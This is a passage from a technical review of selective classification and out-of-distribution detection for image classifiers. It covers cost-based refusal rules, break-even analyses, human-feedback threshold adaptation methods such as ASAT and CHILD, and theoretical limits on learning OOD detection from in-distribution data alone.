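*Selective classification* is the study of when a classifier should decline to answer because it is unsure of the class. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, combine it with OOD detection. They minimise a weighted sum of wrong classes and accepted OOD inputs, with a limit on the share of inputs that the system may refuse. A price on refusals can replace that limit, which leaves a cost for each of the three errors:

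$$(1-\pi)\Big[c_w \Pr_{\text{in}}(\text{accepted, wrong class}) + c_r \Pr_{\text{in}}(\text{refused})\Big] + \pi\, c_o \Pr_{\text{semantic}}(\text{accepted})$$

Here π is the share of inputs that are semantic OOD, and the rest are ID. The penalties are c_w for predicting the wrong class, c_r for refusing an ID input and c_o for accepting an OOD input.

The best rule follows from comparing the two options for a single picture x. Let p_in(x) and p_⊥(x) be the densities of ID and semantic OOD inputs at x. Refusing x has an expected cost of (1 − π)c_r p_in(x). If the system accepts x, it should name the most probable class, which is wrong with probability u(x) = 1 − max_y P(y | x). The expected cost is then (1 − π)c_w p_in(x)u(x) + πc_o p_⊥(x). Dividing both costs by (1 − π)p_in(x) shows that the system should refuse when

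$$c_w\,u(x) + c_o\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_\bot(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_r$$

The first term is the risk of naming the wrong class, and the second is the risk that the picture belongs to no known class. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) derives the same rule and also allows a penalty for correctly refusing an OOD input, for example to account for a reviewer's time. The rule subtracts this penalty from c_o.

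Suppose that a wrong class and an accepted OOD input each cost 1, refusing an ID input costs 0.3, and 10% of inputs are OOD. The density ratio then has a weight of 1/9. These pictures have made-up values:

| Picture | Class uncertainty u | OOD-to-ID density ratio | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | accept |
| Cat seen from behind | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.21 | accept |
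| Half-hidden dog | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.51 | refuse |
| House number | 0.06 | 20 | 2.28 | refuse |
| Deer | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.37 | refuse |

Neither column is enough on its own to decide which images to refuse. A softmax threshold strict enough to refuse the house number would also refuse the cat, and so would a density-ratio threshold strict enough to refuse the half-hidden dog. Applying two separate thresholds would still let the deer through. Its uncertainty is below 0.3 and its density ratio is below 2.7, so neither value alone is reason enough to refuse it, but the two combined are.

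If accepting OOD inputs carries no penalty, the rule reduces to a threshold on the softmax probability, which Chow proposed in 1970. If misclassification carries no penalty, it reduces to a threshold on the density ratio. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that the density ratio also gives the best possible ROC curve. The score that does best on FPR95 and AUROC is therefore ideal only for a system whose misclassifications don't matter.

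### Estimating the two quantities

The true class probabilities and density ratios are unknown, so Narasimhan and colleagues put estimates into the rule, making it a *plug-in estimator*. Their black-box version needs only a classifier trained on ID data. It uses the largest softmax probability to measure class uncertainty and an existing OOD score in place of the density ratio.

Their loss-based version trains a classifier with a separate ID/OOD output, using an unlabelled pool as the OOD half of the data. That output estimates how common a picture is in the pool relative to the ID data, so it needs a correction for the ID pictures in the pool:

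$$\frac{p_\bot(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} - (1-\pi)\right)$$

In this formula, π is the OOD share of the pool. The method estimates π from a few pictures known to be ID, for which the term in brackets should be zero. If only 10% of the pool is OOD, the correction multiplies any error in the estimated pool ratio by ten.

Pictures that people have marked ⊥ don't need this correction, but AHA's detector still couldn't be used directly in the rule. Its sigmoid loss doesn't estimate a density ratio, and AHA selects pictures near the crossover, so its ⊥ pictures aren't a random sample of OOD inputs. Developers could retrain the detector with a logistic loss and reweight the labelled pictures, though neither human-feedback paper tries this.

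Narasimhan and colleagues tested the estimators with CIFAR-100 as ID data and a pool that was 90% random web pictures. The figures below use textures as the OOD test pictures. They show the average penalty per accepted input over all refusal rates, with an accepted OOD input penalized three times as much as a wrong class. Lower figures are better.

| Method | 1% OOD in the test set | 25% | 50% | 75% |
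|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, softmax score | 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.344 | 0.520 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.083 | 0.148 | 0.259 | 0.440 |
| Separate output, simple rule | 0.113 | 0.162 | 0.258 | 0.428 |
| Loss-based plug-in | 0.062 | 0.132 | 0.249 | 0.430 |
| Black-box plug-in, feature-size score | 0.063 | 0.139 | 0.245 | 0.422 |

When only 1% of the inputs are OOD, both baselines trained on the pool do worse than an ordinary classifier. The loss-based plug-in uses nearly the same training loss as the separate output with the simple rule, so most of the improvement from 0.113 to 0.062 probably comes from the refusal rule. The poor result when OOD inputs are rare therefore doesn't show that training on outliers ruined the classifier.

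Training on outliers can still make it harder to tell which ID predictions are wrong. In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions. Outlier exposure raised the share of wrong predictions accepted from 30.2% to 38.8%. If a classifier makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 pictures, that lets through 43 more of them. A 0.4-point drop in accuracy would add about as many mistakes, but ID accuracy measured before refusal doesn't show this increase. Zhu and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowers the network's confidence in its correct predictions, bringing it closer to its confidence in the wrong ones.

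The quality of the density-ratio estimate limits how well the plug-in rule works. On ImageNet, Narasimhan and colleagues' black-box version with another OOD score beat all their baselines on five of eight OOD sources. On textures, though, it did worse than the softmax score alone (0.252 against 0.220, where lower is better). Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) retested the black-box rule on CIFAR-100 in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* and found almost no gain. With the feature-size score, it had the same F1 as plain softmax to two decimal places. F1 here combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of ID inputs that get a correct answer.

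A better density ratio makes a much larger difference. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, learned the ratio for an ImageNet classifier from pictures known to be OOD, and tested on other pictures from the same source. When the OOD pictures were textures, their overall cost measure was 12.2% for softmax alone, 11.8% for the ratio alone and 4.5% for the weighted sum of the two. Annotators who mark pictures ⊥ produce clean OOD samples, which Franc and colleagues call impossible to obtain in practice. Labels may not be essential, since an unlabelled pool that was half OOD gave 4.4%, though such a pool is much richer in OOD pictures than the human-feedback benchmark. Franc and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably learn the best rule from ID data alone without assumptions about the distributions.

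### A break-even calculation

In Bai and colleagues' experiment with textures, the ordinary classifier has an ID accuracy of 94.84%, and its energy score has an FPR95 of 52.79%. AHA has an ID accuracy of 94.54% and an FPR95 of 5.63%. Both detectors refuse 5% of ID pictures, so those refusals cancel out. If all errors cost the same and no inputs are covariate-shifted, AHA makes fewer errors when

$$\pi\,(0.5279 - 0.0563) > (1-\pi)\,(0.9484 - 0.9454)$$

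This holds when π is above 0.63%. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, AHA accepts 47 fewer OOD pictures than the ordinary classifier and misclassifies about 30 more ID ones. If only 0.1% are OOD, it accepts about 5 fewer OOD pictures and still misclassifies 30 more ID ones, so the ordinary classifier is better.

The break-even point moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Comparison | AHA is better above this OOD share |
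|---|---|
| Equal costs, energy score | 0.6% |
| Accepting an OOD input costs ten times as much as a wrong class | 0.06% |
| Accepting an OOD input costs a tenth as much as a wrong class | 6.0% |
| Equal costs, Mahalanobis score for the ordinary classifier | 3.1% |
| Equal costs, ordinary classifier with no detector | at most 5.3% |

The Mahalanobis score detects textures much better than the energy score, so AHA has less room to improve on it. The 0.3-point accuracy difference is also uncertain, because accuracy usually varies by about that much between training runs. If the true difference were zero, AHA would be the better choice at any OOD share above zero.

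A more basic problem is that ID accuracy includes predictions on pictures that the detector then refuses. The ordinary classifier gets 5.16% of ID pictures wrong, and its detector refuses 5% of them. The share of ID pictures that are both accepted and misclassified could therefore be anywhere from 0.16%, if every refused picture was misclassified, to 5.16%, if none was. For AHA, the range is 0.46% to 5.46%. The break-even share could be anywhere from zero to 10.1%, depending on where the two systems fall within these ranges.

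The extremes are unlikely, but a modest difference matters too. Suppose the ordinary detector refuses 40% of its classifier's mistakes and AHA's refuses 30%. The ordinary system then accepts and misclassifies 3.10% of ID pictures, and AHA 3.82%, which raises the break-even share from 0.6% to 1.5%. Such a difference could well occur, because an energy score tends to be low when no class fits well, whereas AHA's detection loss rewards accepting all labelled ID pictures, including those that are hard to classify. The published results don't include how many mistakes either detector refuses.

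Even a detector that makes fewer errors than another may not be worth using. At the break-even share of 0.63%, 10,000 inputs contain 63 OOD pictures. AHA refuses about 59 of them, along with 497 ID pictures. If all errors count equally, refusing a picture that the classifier would have got wrong replaces one error with another, while refusing one that it would have got right adds an error. The detector therefore reduces the total only if the classifier would have got more than about 438 of those 497 ID pictures wrong, which is hard to believe. The developers would do better to accept more inputs, by lowering the threshold or switching the detector off.

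Refusing an input is often much less harmful than giving a wrong answer, for example when a person can quickly check the refused inputs. If refusing an ID input is a tenth as harmful as misclassifying one, AHA with its detector does better than the ordinary classifier with no detector once OOD inputs make up about 0.8% of the total, or possibly less.

Covariate-shifted inputs could matter more than any of the factors above. On the same benchmark, AHA classifies 90.5% of noisy pictures correctly, compared with 75.1% for the ordinary classifier. If 2% of the known-class inputs were noisy in this way, AHA would misclassify fewer pictures overall, even with no OOD inputs. This assumes that the two detectors refuse the same number of noisy pictures, which the published figures don't show.

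### Telling misclassified ID inputs from OOD inputs

In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) tested how well detectors distinguish misclassified ID pictures from OOD pictures. They applied 20 detection scores to 396 classifiers, most of them trained on partly wrong labels. For each pair of score and classifier, they computed one AUROC with only the correctly classified ID pictures and another with only the misclassified ones.

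With misclassified ID pictures, the largest softmax probability had a median AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance. Only four of the 20 scores reached a median of 60%, and none of the others exceeded 55%. The four best scores all use the network's internal features, whereas softmax and energy use only its class outputs. The problem also appeared in pretrained networks recognising bird species or aircraft models, including those trained on clean labels. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues didn't test detectors trained on OOD examples, so AHA's detector might do better.

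The usual AUROC can hide this weakness because it is a weighted average of the two. If a is the classifier's accuracy on ID inputs,

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 93% on correctly classified pictures and 50% on misclassified ones. Its overall AUROC is 90.9% if the classifier's accuracy is 95%, but 75.8% if the accuracy is 60%. A method that improves the classifier can therefore raise the reported AUROC without improving detection on either group, so comparing AUROC across classifiers with very different accuracies can be misleading.

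Whether the weakness matters depends on what the system should refuse. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the ideal monitor as one that rejects exactly the inputs the model gets wrong. Such a monitor does not need to distinguish misclassified ID pictures from OOD pictures, so an AUROC of 50% between them is harmless. The distinction matters if the two groups need different treatment afterwards, for example if a known disease goes to one specialist and an unknown one to another.

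Standard detection measures can improve when the system gets worse. If a new detector ranks misclassified ID pictures above most OOD pictures, its AUROC goes up, but the system may then accept more of the misclassified pictures and give more wrong answers. In an example by Franc and colleagues on synthetic data, two scores have the same AUROC of 0.88. At a TPR of 70% and an FPR of at most 20%, the system misclassifies 15.7% of the ID inputs it accepts with the first score and 13.3% with the second, which combines class uncertainty and the density ratio.

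Combining scores helps less when developers can't choose the thresholds using the kind of OOD inputs the system will face. Li and colleagues set separate thresholds for class confidence and OOD detection, using CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD validation set, then tested the system with handwritten digits as the OOD inputs. Two thresholds gave an F1 of 26.0, compared with 24.9 for the better single threshold. Choosing both thresholds on the test data would have given 31.9, so setting them on a different kind of OOD input lowered F1 by 5.9 points, far more than the 1.1 points gained by adding the second score.

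## How are OOD labels used once the classifier is deployed?

Thresholds chosen on one kind of OOD input can work badly on another, as Li and colleagues found. A deployed system can avoid some of this problem by learning from the inputs it receives. People often have to check refused inputs anyway, and each check produces a label showing whether the refusal was right. These labels arrive one at a time, so the developers can't first rank a stored pool of inputs, as OOD-HF and AHA do before retraining. Without changing the classifier, they can use the labels to move the detector's threshold, retrain its score, or build a store of examples that adjusts later scores.

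### Moving only the threshold

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, keep a fixed OOD score and adjust its threshold after every input. The developers choose a limit ε on the FPR, such as 5%. An expert reviews every input the system refuses, and reviews each accepted input with probability p, which is 20% in the experiments. The system then picks the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR safely under ε. Of the thresholds that meet this limit, the lowest accepts the most ID inputs and so requires the least review.

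Without the random checks on accepted inputs, the system would never find out which OOD inputs it had let through. But the checks cover only a sample, so each OOD input found that way has to count 1/p times. Suppose 1,000 OOD inputs arrive, and the system refuses 960 and accepts 40. With p = 0.2, the expert sees all 960 refused inputs and about 8 of the accepted ones. Counting every input once would give an FPR of 8/968, or 0.8%. Giving each of the 8 a weight of 5 recovers the true value:

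$$\widehat{\text{FPR}} = \frac{8\times 5}{960 + 8\times 5} = 4\%$$

The estimate depends on which inputs the expert happens to see. If the expert saw 12 of the 40 accepted inputs, it would be 5.9%, and with 4 it would be 2.0%. The same labels give estimates for other thresholds. If only 3 of the 8 score above a higher threshold, the estimate at that threshold is 15/1,000, or 1.5%.

(Vishwakarma and colleagues divide by the number of OOD inputs, and their proof that the estimate is unbiased needs that number to include accepted ones that nobody reviewed. A deployed system can't count those. Dividing by the summed weights, as above, avoids the problem.)

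To allow for chance, the system adds a margin ψ to the estimate and requires the sum to stay at or below ε:

$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{3c}{N}\left[2\log\log\left(\frac{3cN}{2}\right) + \log\frac{2L}{\delta}\right]}, \qquad c = 1 - b + \frac{b}{p^2}$$

Here N is the number of OOD inputs found so far, L is the number of candidate thresholds, and b is the share of the N that came from random checks. The factor c widens the margin because the randomly checked inputs carry large weights. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only at one sample size fixed in advance, so if a system rechecked it after every input, the interval would eventually miss the true value. The double logarithm keeps the margin valid at every sample size simultaneously, and it grows so slowly that ψ still shrinks at roughly the rate 1/√N.

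In their experiments, Vishwakarma and colleagues use a margin of the same form with smaller constants. For the 1,000 OOD inputs above, the margin is about 3.2 percentage points. The current threshold has an estimate of 4%, so its upper bound is about 7.2%, which exceeds a 5% limit. The system raises the threshold until at most 3 of the 8 sampled inputs score above it, which lowers the upper bound to 4.7%.

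### What the FPR guarantee covers

Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the FPR stays at or below ε at all times after an initial period. The proof assumes that inputs arrive independently and that their distributions don't change. But a change in the ID data or in the share of OOD inputs wouldn't raise the FPR, because the FPR depends only on the OOD inputs.

The limit applies to OOD inputs on average, not to each kind. If one unlisted disease makes up 4% of a clinic's OOD images, the detector could accept every image of it and still meet a 5% limit.

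The threshold starts at infinity, so experts review everything until the margin is small enough. The next table shows how long this took on simulated scores with ε = 5%, averaged over ten runs. The last column gives the time until the FPR stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the limit, when the threshold was no longer much too strict.

| OOD share | Inputs before the system accepts any | OOD inputs among them | Inputs until FPR is near the limit |
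|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | about 354 | 37,534 |
| 5% | 7,054 | about 353 | 32,473 |
| 10% | 3,549 | about 355 | 17,312 |
| 20% | 1,770 | about 354 | 6,500 |

The system needs about 354 OOD inputs in every row. If only 1% of inputs were OOD, experts would have to review about 35,000 inputs before the system accepted any, far more than the 1,000 labels in the main OOD-HF and AHA experiments.

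These times also rely on the smaller constants, which the theorem doesn't cover. With the theorem's own constants, 1,000 candidate thresholds and the paper's δ of 0.2, the system would need about 17,500 OOD inputs, roughly 50 times as many. Vishwakarma and colleagues chose the smaller constants by simulating coin tosses until the failure rate was below 5%. They appear to have averaged failures at each time separately, which is a weaker standard than never failing during a whole run. Even if the theorem applied, a δ of 0.2 would allow one deployment in five to break the limit at some point.

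With the smaller margin, the FPR stayed below the 5% limit in CIFAR-10 tests where the OOD source did not change and the score was based on distance to the nearest training images. The FPR was far above 5% with a fixed threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, and it also exceeded the limit when the estimate was used without a margin.

### Learning a new score during use

Moving the threshold can't fix a score that ranks inputs badly. If many OOD pictures score above ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, an FPR of 5% requires rejecting many CIFAR-10 pictures too. *ASAT* (adaptive scoring, adaptive threshold; Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2026) uses the same reviews to learn a better score as well as the threshold. It looks for the score and threshold that give the highest TPR while keeping the FPR at or below ε.

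Like WOODS, ASAT replaces each yes-or-no decision with a logistic function, in this case the steep σ(50(g(x) − λ)). An input 0.02 above the threshold counts as 73% accepted, and one 0.1 above it as 99%. The training loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\widetilde{\text{TPR}} + 1.5\,\widetilde{\text{FPR}}$$

where the tildes mark the smoothed rates. Apart from the steeper curve, the 1/p weights and the factor of 1.5, this is the detection loss of OOD-HF and AHA, up to a constant. There is no classification loss.

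Retraining after every input would take a lot of compute, so ASAT waits until reviewers have found enough new OOD inputs. In the tests with an unchanging OOD source, it retrains after every 100 of these inputs for the first 2,000, every 500 for the next 10,000, and every 1,000 after that.

A new score replaces the old one only if it raises the estimated TPR by more than

$$2\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

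where n is the number of stored ID examples. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.2, the new score has to gain about 3 points. This stops ASAT from switching because of a chance improvement. But the test uses the same ID examples that trained the new score, so it still favours the new score somewhat.

The loss penalises a high FPR but doesn't prevent it, so the threshold learned in training may break the FPR limit. ASAT discards that threshold and uses Vishwakarma and colleagues' method to find a safe one for the new score. The margin is slightly wider because it now has to hold for every score the system deploys.

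### The guarantee and the experiments use different versions

A network trained on a few hundred OOD inputs will usually separate those inputs better than new ones, so estimating its FPR on its training inputs can make a threshold look safer than it is. Yamada and colleagues prove their guarantee for a version of ASAT that avoids this by estimating each score's FPR only from inputs that arrive after training. This version keeps the old score in use until the new one has a safe threshold.

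All the experiments use the other version, which reuses the training inputs, deploys new scores immediately and has smaller constants in the margin. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge this but do not explain why reusing the inputs works as well as it does.

The guaranteed version might be impractical. With the proved margin, 1,000 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.2, a score would need about 29,500 OOD inputs before it could be used to accept anything at a 5% limit. The simulated streams each contain only 20,000 OOD inputs out of 100,000. Even with the smaller constants, a score needs about 500 fresh OOD inputs, but the early schedule trains a new score after every 100. Developers would have to retrain less often or test several scores in parallel.

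On OpenOOD, a standard collection of detection benchmarks, the practical version did well. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and 20% OOD inputs, ASAT and threshold-only adjustment both kept the FPR below 5%. ASAT started with a lower TPR because of its wider margin but soon overtook the other method. When both began with the energy score, ASAT's TPR ended over 40% higher, both for CIFAR-100 images and for a mixture of similar-looking sources. ASAT also had the higher TPR with ImageNet as ID data. An ordinary ID/OOD classifier retrained on the reviewed inputs exceeded the 5% FPR limit, which neither its training nor its threshold enforced.

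Yamada and colleagues also varied the limit on simulated data:

| FPR limit | Inputs before the system accepts any | Final FPR | Final TPR | Best possible TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66,004 | 0.2% | 49.6% | 71.1% |
| 5% | 2,534 | 4.2% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| 10% | 672 | 9.0% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| 20% | 209 | 19.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Tightening the limit from 5% to 1% makes the initial wait 26 times as long, because the margin has to be one-fifth as large and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of OOD inputs. A hospital that wanted a 1% limit would still refuse half of its ID inputs after 100,000 cases. These simulations mainly test the threshold, because each input is a single number and the score is a linear function of it, so training can't improve the ranking.

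### When the OOD inputs change

Neither guarantee applies if the kind of OOD input changes. In one simulation, Vishwakarma and colleagues moved the mean OOD score from −6 to −5 halfway through. This shift raises the FPR from 5% to about 8% at the threshold that was best for the old inputs. Labels collected before the shift then keep the FPR estimate too low for a long time.

Both papers address this by using only the most recent OOD labels, for example the last 5,000. A shorter window adapts faster, but it limits how small the margin can get. With 5,000 labels and the threshold-only method's constants, the margin can't fall below about 1.4 points, so the threshold has to stay stricter than necessary. If only 1% of inputs are OOD, those 5,000 labels would span half a million inputs.

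Vishwakarma and colleagues also use the margin to detect a change. If the estimated FPR minus the margin is above ε, the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. A cautious system can then empty the window and send everything to experts again, which immediately reduces the FPR to zero but also reduces the TPR to zero.

ASAT is more vulnerable to such changes because it has fitted its score to the old OOD inputs. When the OOD source changed from photographs of places to CIFAR-100 pictures, ASAT exceeded the limit by more than threshold-only adjustment did, but it recovered quickly and ended with a higher TPR. Changes from easy OOD inputs, such as handwritten digits and house numbers, to ones that resemble CIFAR-10 caused violations, while changes in the other direction caused none.

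### Storing reviewed examples

The CHILD method of Ye and colleagues adds physician review to an existing detector, without training anything after deployment. Physicians review at most 5% of the images. The method splits the scores seen so far into a low and a high group, and selects images that score just above the split. The detector would narrowly accept these images, and an OOD image among them could do the most harm.

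Each reviewed image goes into an ID store or an OOD store, in the form of the features that the network computes for it. For a new image, CHILD finds the highest cosine similarity to any image in each store, S_in and S_⊥, and adjusts the score:

$$g'(x) = g(x) + 0.08\,\big(S_{\text{in}} - S_\bot + h\big)$$

The term h is 0 unless at least one of the similarities reaches 0.8. It is then +1 if the ID store has the closer match and −1 if the OOD store does. With S_in = 0.60 and S_⊥ = 0.75, the score falls by 0.012. If S_⊥ were 0.85, it would fall by 0.10. When h is not 0, it accounts for most of the change in the score, and a tiny difference between the similarities can decide its sign. For example, S_in = 0.84 and S_⊥ = 0.85 lower the score by 0.08.

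Ye and colleagues tested CHILD on two sets of skin images (ISIC-4 and Skin-40), one of bowel tissue (NCT-CRC) and one of breast tissue (BreakHis). CHILD runs on top of OODD, a detector that stores OOD-looking inputs without human review. The table gives FPR95 in percent. "Similarity only" leaves out h.

| Labels and adjustment | ISIC-4 | Skin-40 | NCT-CRC | BreakHis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
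| No labels | 85.37 | 75.72 | 51.31 | 78.13 | 72.63 |
| Pseudo-labels, full adjustment | 81.34 | 74.35 | 45.67 | 80.21 | 70.39 |
| Random images, similarity only | 83.98 | 75.10 | 44.16 | 80.77 | 71.00 |
| Random images, full adjustment | 70.02 | 82.03 | 17.89 | 80.14 | 62.52 |
| CHILD | 67.74 | 73.73 | 22.36 | 77.24 | 60.26 |

CHILD lowers the average by 12.4 points, but about 94% of that reduction comes from ISIC-4 and NCT-CRC. On ISIC-4, part of the gain is due to OODD's poor starting result. ReAct, another detector that uses no labels, had an FPR95 of 69.82% there, about 2 points worse than CHILD.

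The main comparison with random querying, 71.00% against 60.26%, overstates the value of choosing which images to review, because the random version leaves out h. Random querying reaches 62.52% with the full adjustment, so selection accounts for only about 2 points of the average gain. Selection may still make the method safer, because on Skin-40 the full adjustment did worse with labels for randomly chosen images than with no labels, and CHILD's selection avoided that.

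Pseudo-labels, the system's own guesses used in place of physicians' answers, gave little improvement. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) explains how such guesses can make a detector worse. A detector that stores its most OOD-looking inputs as examples of OOD will store odd-looking ID inputs when a batch contains no OOD ones. Similar ID inputs then look more OOD, so the detector stores more of them. In streams where at most 10% of inputs were OOD and these arrived in bursts, ID inputs soon made up over 90% of the store, and average AUROC fell by 16 points.

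Balachandran proves that a detector can prevent this without labels if it judges each candidate against a fixed reserve of examples instead of the growing store. A detector does need labels to determine whether more unusual inputs are arriving because the ID data has changed or because OOD inputs that look just like unusual ID inputs have appeared. The unlabelled stream can be identical in both cases, so a method without labels that limits wrong refusals in the first case must miss some OOD inputs in the second. Physicians' answers can distinguish the two cases. CHILD's stores contain only reviewed images, but it still uses OODD's unreviewed store underneath.

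CHILD sets no limit on the FPR, and it would be hard to derive one from its labels, because OOD images that score well above the review range are never checked and no weighting can correct for their absence. Adding a small random sample of accepted images would make it possible to estimate the FPR, but Ye and colleagues don't test this. CHILD's FPR95 of 60% is also far above the 5% limit in the other two methods.

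Storing a diagnosis for each OOD image is more useful than storing only an "out of scope" judgment. If the developers later add diseases to the class list, they can use the diagnoses to find which images to move from the OOD store to the ID store. Without diagnoses, a physician would have to review the images again.

### Correcting a memory of normal products

*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) describes a similar method for factory inspection. The detector stores features from small patches of normal product images and flags anything far from all of them. When a reviewer marks a flagged product as normal, the system also stores the features of that product's unfamiliar patches.

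Such corrections significantly improved detection for 12 of 15 product types when the memory was built from only ten normal images, but helped for only four with a full memory. Choosing uncertain images for review worked no better than choosing errors at random. Storing confirmed defects in a second memory lowered AUROC by 23 points for pills and 30 for screws. This is a reason to doubt that an OOD store like CHILD's would work well in general, although the two systems compare images differently.

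Abbas and colleagues also show that this kind of method can easily mislead its users. Accuracy on the reviewed images rises towards 100% because the memory now contains patches from those images, but for metal grids, detection on other images got worse. Developers should therefore measure performance on images that have never entered the memory.

### Accuracy stays the same, but people do more work

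Threshold-only adjustment and CHILD don't change the classifier, by design. ASAT doesn't change it in the published experiments either, although it trains a two-layer network on the fixed classifier's features. Training this network leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, so class predictions stay the same and ID accuracy can't fall. AHA, by comparison, loses 0.2 to 0.3 points of ID accuracy on CIFAR-10.

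In ASAT's simulation, limiting FPR to 5% meant that the detector ended up refusing 12.6% of ID inputs, compared with the 5% that FPR95 allows. Experts reviewed about 46,000 of the 100,000 inputs, and roughly 27,000 of those were ID. Checking 5% of accepted inputs instead of 20% cut the number of reviewed inputs to about 36,000, with almost the same TPR and FPR.

The workload looks worse when OOD inputs are rare. If they made up 1% of the stream and the detector operated at the same threshold, experts would review about 3,070 of every 10,000 inputs to find 97 of the 100 OOD ones. Some of that effort would still be useful, since an expert who reviews a refused ID input can also supply the right class. But because experts would have to review 31% of inputs, the system would save much less work than you would expect from its accuracy.

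Most of what reviewers learn about ID inputs also goes unused. Threshold-only adjustment and ASAT estimate the FPR from OOD labels alone, and ASAT computes the TPR from ID examples collected before deployment. With either method, if the detector refused a noisy picture of a dog every day and an expert labeled it "dog" every time, those labels would never make the detector more likely to accept such pictures. CHILD would store the picture and raise the score of similar ones, but the classifier would not get better at telling dogs from cats in noisy pictures. Yamada and colleagues leave covariate-shifted inputs to future work.

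Other systems do use labels from the stream to change the classifier. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) selects which batches of inputs to query, requests one label from each, and updates the model with it. *Segmentation Assisted Incremental Test Time Adaptation in an Open World* (2025) allows ten labels per 1,000 inputs, favours inputs from unseen classes, and adds those classes to the class list. These updates could improve shifted accuracy but could also lower ID accuracy. They would also complicate ASAT's FPR control, because ASAT's score depends on the classifier's features. After each update to those features, the developers would need to recheck the threshold on new OOD inputs.

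## Do the gains survive new kinds of input and wrong labels?

AHA's FPR95 on house numbers is 0.1%, but its detector had already trained on house numbers with the label ⊥. Bai and colleagues build a separate wild pool for each semantic OOD source, train a detector on labels from that pool and test it on the same source. AHA's average FPR95 of 3.5% over five sources therefore comes from five detectors, each tested on a source it had trained on.

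The detectors are tested on new pictures. SVHN comes with its own test set, and most other sources are split into a training pool (49% of the pictures), a validation pool (21%) and a test set (30%). Bai and colleagues use the same splits for OOD-HF. So the low error rates can't come from memorising individual pictures, but they show only that a detector can recognise new pictures from a collection it has trained on. Neither paper tests a detector on a source that was missing from its training pool.

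Accuracy on shifted data has the same limitation, since each CIFAR-10 run uses the same type of corruption for training and testing. Bai and colleagues note that the theorem for OOD-HF also covers only the kind of shifted data that the annotators labelled.

The results also depend on what else is in the pool. OOD-HF's FPR95 on textures was 1.1% when the shifted pictures had Gaussian blur and 8.4% when they had frosted-glass blur, with textures from the same collection in both cases. Pictures with frosted-glass blur are hard to classify, so they probably rank high and take up labels that would otherwise go to textures.

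The argument for this design is that wild data comes from where the classifier is used and so, according to Bai and colleagues, "naturally captures environmental test-time OOD distributions". This is reasonable for common outliers. If a roadside camera has photographed deer all year, labelled photos of them are a good guide to next year's deer. Developers can also repeat the labelling when new kinds of input appear, although one round was enough in the experiments.

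The defence is weaker for rare outliers. If one kind makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs, a pool of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. A kind that first appears after the developers have collected the pool gets no labels until the next round. Bai and colleagues criticise earlier methods for struggling with unforeseen OOD distributions, but their own benchmark doesn't include any. They suggest combining their method with CLIP when inputs keep changing, but report no experiment on this.

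### What a learner can know from ID data alone

For an unlabelled kind of outlier, the detector has to rely on what it knows about the ID data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, studied how far this can go. Their learner sees only ID examples in training. At test time, a share π of inputs is OOD, and the learner's error is

$$R = (1-\pi)(1-\text{TPR}) + \pi\,\text{FPR}$$

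The learning algorithm is given a set of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions, but not the true pair. OOD detection is *learnable* for that set if some algorithm, given enough examples, can get as close as you like to the lowest possible error with high probability for every pair. Learnability is *uniform* if one sample size is enough for every pair, and *non-uniform* if the number of examples needed can depend on the pair.

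If the same input can come from both distributions, no detector can be perfect. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, found that detection can be impossible even under fairly strict assumptions. For distributions that never overlap, they showed that uniform learning is impossible for detectors from a class of limited flexibility, as measured by the VC dimension. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that non-uniform learning is impossible too, no matter how flexible the detector is.

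This is because any finite set of ID examples fits infinitely many pairs of distributions. In one of their constructions, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the right detector accepts every number except one. The exception can't be identified from ID examples. This class of detectors has a VC dimension of only 1, so the example disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a class simple enough for ordinary supervised learning contains a perfect detector.

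Garov and Chaudhuri also show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π) for every non-overlapping pair. If 10% of inputs are OOD, that limit is 9%. Accepting every input without a detector gives an error of 10%, so the best possible guarantee improves on this by at most one percentage point.

Stronger assumptions make detection learnable:

| Assumption | Learnable from ID data? | A rule that works |
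|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs never overlap | no | none |
| A gap of known width separates them | yes | accept inputs closer than that width to a training example |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density changes only gradually | yes | accept inputs very near training examples, or where ID examples are dense |
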